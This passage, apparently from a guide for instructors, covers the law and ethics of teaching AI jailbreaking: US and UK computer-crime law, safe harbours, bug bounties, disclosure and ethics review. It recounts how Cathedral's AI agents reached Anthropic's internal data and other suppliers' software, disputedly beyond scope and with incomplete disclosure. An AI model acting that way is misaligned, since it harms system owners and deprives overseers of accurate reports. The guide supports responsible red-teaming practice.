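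In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to improve security. The department also said that violating a restriction in a website's terms of service was not enough by itself for a federal charge. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* explains that several of the situations in which the department ruled out charges involve questions raised by *Van Buren*.

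A student who uses their own account to make a chatbot swear is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted in the United States. Getting a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order is much riskier, because it resembles one of the Justice Department's examples of a case worth charging, in which someone with access to one email account knowingly reads other people's email.

The 2022 policy gives a class only limited protection. It applies to federal prosecutors, and states have their own computer-crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it has no effect on civil claims, so a company could still sue. The policy may also leave out much of what AI courses do. HackerOne runs programmes for reporting flaws, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework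 to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice may be dangerous without having a security flaw in the usual sense.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 matters more to teachers, because it covers tools as well as access. Section 3A makes it an offence to make or supply a program or data intending it to be used for a computer crime, or to supply either believing it is likely to be used that way. The first offence should not worry an honest teacher, but the second might. In Trabelsi's survey, most students admitted repeating a lab elsewhere. After a result like that, a teacher who handed out the same attack tool the next year with no new precautions would find it harder to deny believing that misuse was likely.

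Section 3A probably does not cover most jailbreak prompts, because using one's own account to persuade a model to answer a forbidden question may not be a computer crime. Code that makes an agent run commands on someone else's server is much closer to what the section was written for.

In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said the British government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. Such a defence might not cover teachers. The following February, Jarvis said a review of the Computer Misuse Act was still under way (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). The next day, the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer proposed requiring ministers to review the need for a defence to the offence of unauthorised access (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026).

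In May the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its planned National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but said the test was whether the law would contain a "clear, workable statutory defence". It also matters to universities whether the defence covers the tools offence, because a defence limited to unauthorised access would protect a researcher who probed a system but not a lecturer who gave a class the code for doing so.

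Germany had a similar debate about security tools when Section 202c of its criminal code took effect in 2007. The section punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Security specialists feared it would outlaw ordinary testing tools, and some took theirs offline. A university lecturer who used such tools in teaching was among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

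The court rejected the complaints in 2009, but it held that a program is not covered just because criminals could use it, and that people who obtain malicious software for legitimate tests lack the required criminal intent. Software for steering a model would surely count as dual-use on this reading. The lecturer's fear was still reasonable, since the answer had been uncertain for two years, and a cautious university might have cancelled a course in the meantime. In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry proposed an explicit exemption for people who look for security flaws in order to report them, but the governing coalition collapsed within days.

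### Content that no permission covers

Permission from a model's owner to jailbreak it does not make it legal to commit a crime in the process. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material. US law has no general exception that lets researchers or teachers produce it, and British law covers realistic AI-made images as well as photographs. All three providers forbid it. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Anthropic's ban extends to fiction and role-play that sexualises minors.

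This leaves developers unable to test directly whether their models would produce such images. In November 2025 the British government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to add a narrow exemption, under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. A university class is very unlikely to qualify, and no teaching purpose requires such tests.

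A teacher should give students a written ban on sexual content involving minors, and avoid image generators in open-ended jailbreaking exercises. If such material appears anyway, the student should stop and tell the teacher at once, but not copy it or send it as evidence, because either act can be a crime.

The law on dangerous instructions is less clear. In Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Academic research counts as a reasonable excuse, but a court might not see a second-year assignment as research. Instructors can avoid this question by using harmless stand-in targets.

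### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two kinds for AI. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. The technical kind matters more to most classes, because a student is far more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

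Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Uncertainty also led some researchers to choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. Official access programmes did not solve the problem, because access seemed to depend partly on knowing someone at the company. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

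Companies might reasonably worry that misusers would claim the same protection. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that providers let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify. This would suit teaching particularly well, because a provider could check with a university whether someone claiming to be a student was one. But universities would have to supervise these accounts properly, and a stolen one would be valuable to a criminal. It would be sensible for the accounts to expire at the end of term.

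The legal half of the proposal has made some progress. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies can choose to adopt. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else does. The promise covers safety problems as well as ordinary security flaws, which fills the gap that Cohen saw in the 2022 policy. However, it only applies to companies that have joined, and at least one leading provider, OpenAI, still bans unsolicited testing, including safety research.

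### Access programmes and bug bounties

Companies also choose some testers themselves. OpenAI selects a network of outside red teamers through applications and commissions them for particular jobs, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Its Daybreak Defence Network, which is for defenders, includes the SpecterOps course for working professionals. Lagonsin reports that participants get access to OpenAI's latest models.

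Anthropic lets people apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. A verified user may be able to ask questions that the safeguards would otherwise block, but this is not permission to defeat the safeguards that remain.

Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, are often the most realistic option for a student. Many are open to anyone who meets the age and legal requirements and follows the rules. The rules list which systems and types of flaw qualify, and an ordinary jailbreak may not qualify.

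| Route | Who can use it | Use in teaching |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's safe harbour | Researchers who follow a participating company's rules | Possible for students and instructors |
| OpenAI's red-team network | Individuals whom OpenAI selects | An instructor could apply, but not enrol a class |
| Daybreak course | Security practitioners | Better suited to instructors with security jobs than to students |
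| Anthropic's verification programmes | Applicants who meet each programme's criteria | Worth an instructor's application, but no licence to jailbreak |
| Bug bounties | Usually any eligible person | Suitable for advanced students, within the listed scope |

None of these routes works well for a compulsory assignment, because students can't all count on being admitted and a bounty rewards whoever reports a flaw first. A teacher could offer one as an optional project and have everyone else use a local model. The teacher should also ask providers directly, since all three can make exceptions. A request with a date, a list of accounts and a harmless target is easier to approve than a general one.

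### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Even professionals who start with permission can disagree about how far it goes. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test took place under Anthropic's authorised programme for disclosing vulnerabilities, so the dispute was about the limits of that permission.

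Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to commercial software from other suppliers, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules and not honestly disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

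Cathedral's reply does not fully answer the accusation. A tester can look at very little data and still go outside the agreed scope, or stay within the scope and leave something out of the report. Without the exact rules and a full log of what the agents did, outsiders can't tell who is right. An important discovery wouldn't show that Cathedral followed the rules, either. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report and thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

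The switch to other companies' software complicates permission, because Anthropic can authorize entry to its own systems but may not be able to authorize attacks on a product that another company runs. Neither side has named the suppliers, so outsiders cannot check whether they had agreed to any testing.

Students would be even more likely to drift in this way, because they have less experience and the next system is often one click away. A written scope should list the permitted systems and forbid everything else, including linked services. It should also set out what students must do if they reach real data, which is normally to stop, record how it happened and report it. If students use agents, the teacher should enforce the list with technical limits, since an agent may access a forbidden system before anyone reads its log.

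### Reporting a flaw

Suppose a student testing an approved chatbot finds that a type of message makes the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The student should repeat the attack only often enough to be sure it works, then record the date, model version, settings and exact prompt. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, allows only the steps "minimally required" to prove a flaw exists. Trying the attack on classmates' accounts to see how much it exposes would go too far.

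The teacher then has to work out who is responsible for fixing the flaw. The developer is responsible for a weakness in the model, and whoever built the application is responsible for a badly restricted booking tool. The distinction is not always obvious. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), from November 2026, described dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security had found in software built around Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Despite the headline, the researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. Reporting all the flaws to Anthropic alone would have missed the companies that had to fix their products.

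A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to report safely, because each company needs to know, and telling more people makes a leak more likely. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers had no settled norms about whether to notify companies before publishing, or whether to publish the prompts. Developers are beginning to agree on which jailbreaks are serious. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with partner companies, which could help a teacher decide how urgent a student's discovery is.

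The student should not post the attack before the owner has had time to respond. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Security researchers often allow 90 days, which is most of a university term, and fixes can take longer. According to Matthews, suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had publicly identified, but many of those it had disclosed privately were still unfixed. Marks should therefore depend on the quality of the private report, not on a fix or a public write-up. In the meantime, a student who needs something to show employers can describe the method using a harmless target.

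### When coursework becomes research

Most class exercises do not need approval from an ethics committee. US federal rules apply to research with human subjects, and define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Making a local model print a secret code involves no human subjects. Publishing the result usually does not change that, so the projects in Northeastern's course on how models represent concepts would mostly fall outside these rules, even though they are meant for publication.

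The rules are different when students or teachers study people. If a team asks volunteers to jailbreak a chatbot and records how distressed they become, as Kim and colleagues did, the study needs ethics review before the team recruits anyone. Collecting other people's private conversations with a chatbot may also need review, even if the team never meets those people.

Teachers can start doing research on their own students without noticing, because those students are convenient subjects. A survey used only to improve next year's class is normally course evaluation, but it is probably research if the teacher plans from the start to publish it as evidence that the course works. US rules exempt some studies of normal teaching methods from full review, though secretly counting students' jailbreak attempts would be hard to describe as normal teaching. Universities generally expect the ethics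 office, not the teacher, to decide whether a study qualifies for the exemption.

Consent is also difficult when the researcher grades the students, who may agree because they fear that refusing will lower their marks. A colleague can collect the consent forms and keep the names from the researcher until the grades are final.

An ethics committee's approval doesn't replace permission from a system's owner. The committee considers the people in a study and may know nothing about a provider's terms. It may also have no formal role in a project that involves only models, even if the outputs could be dangerous. A university that wants such projects checked will have to assign someone who understands AI security and make sure the check happens before students begin.
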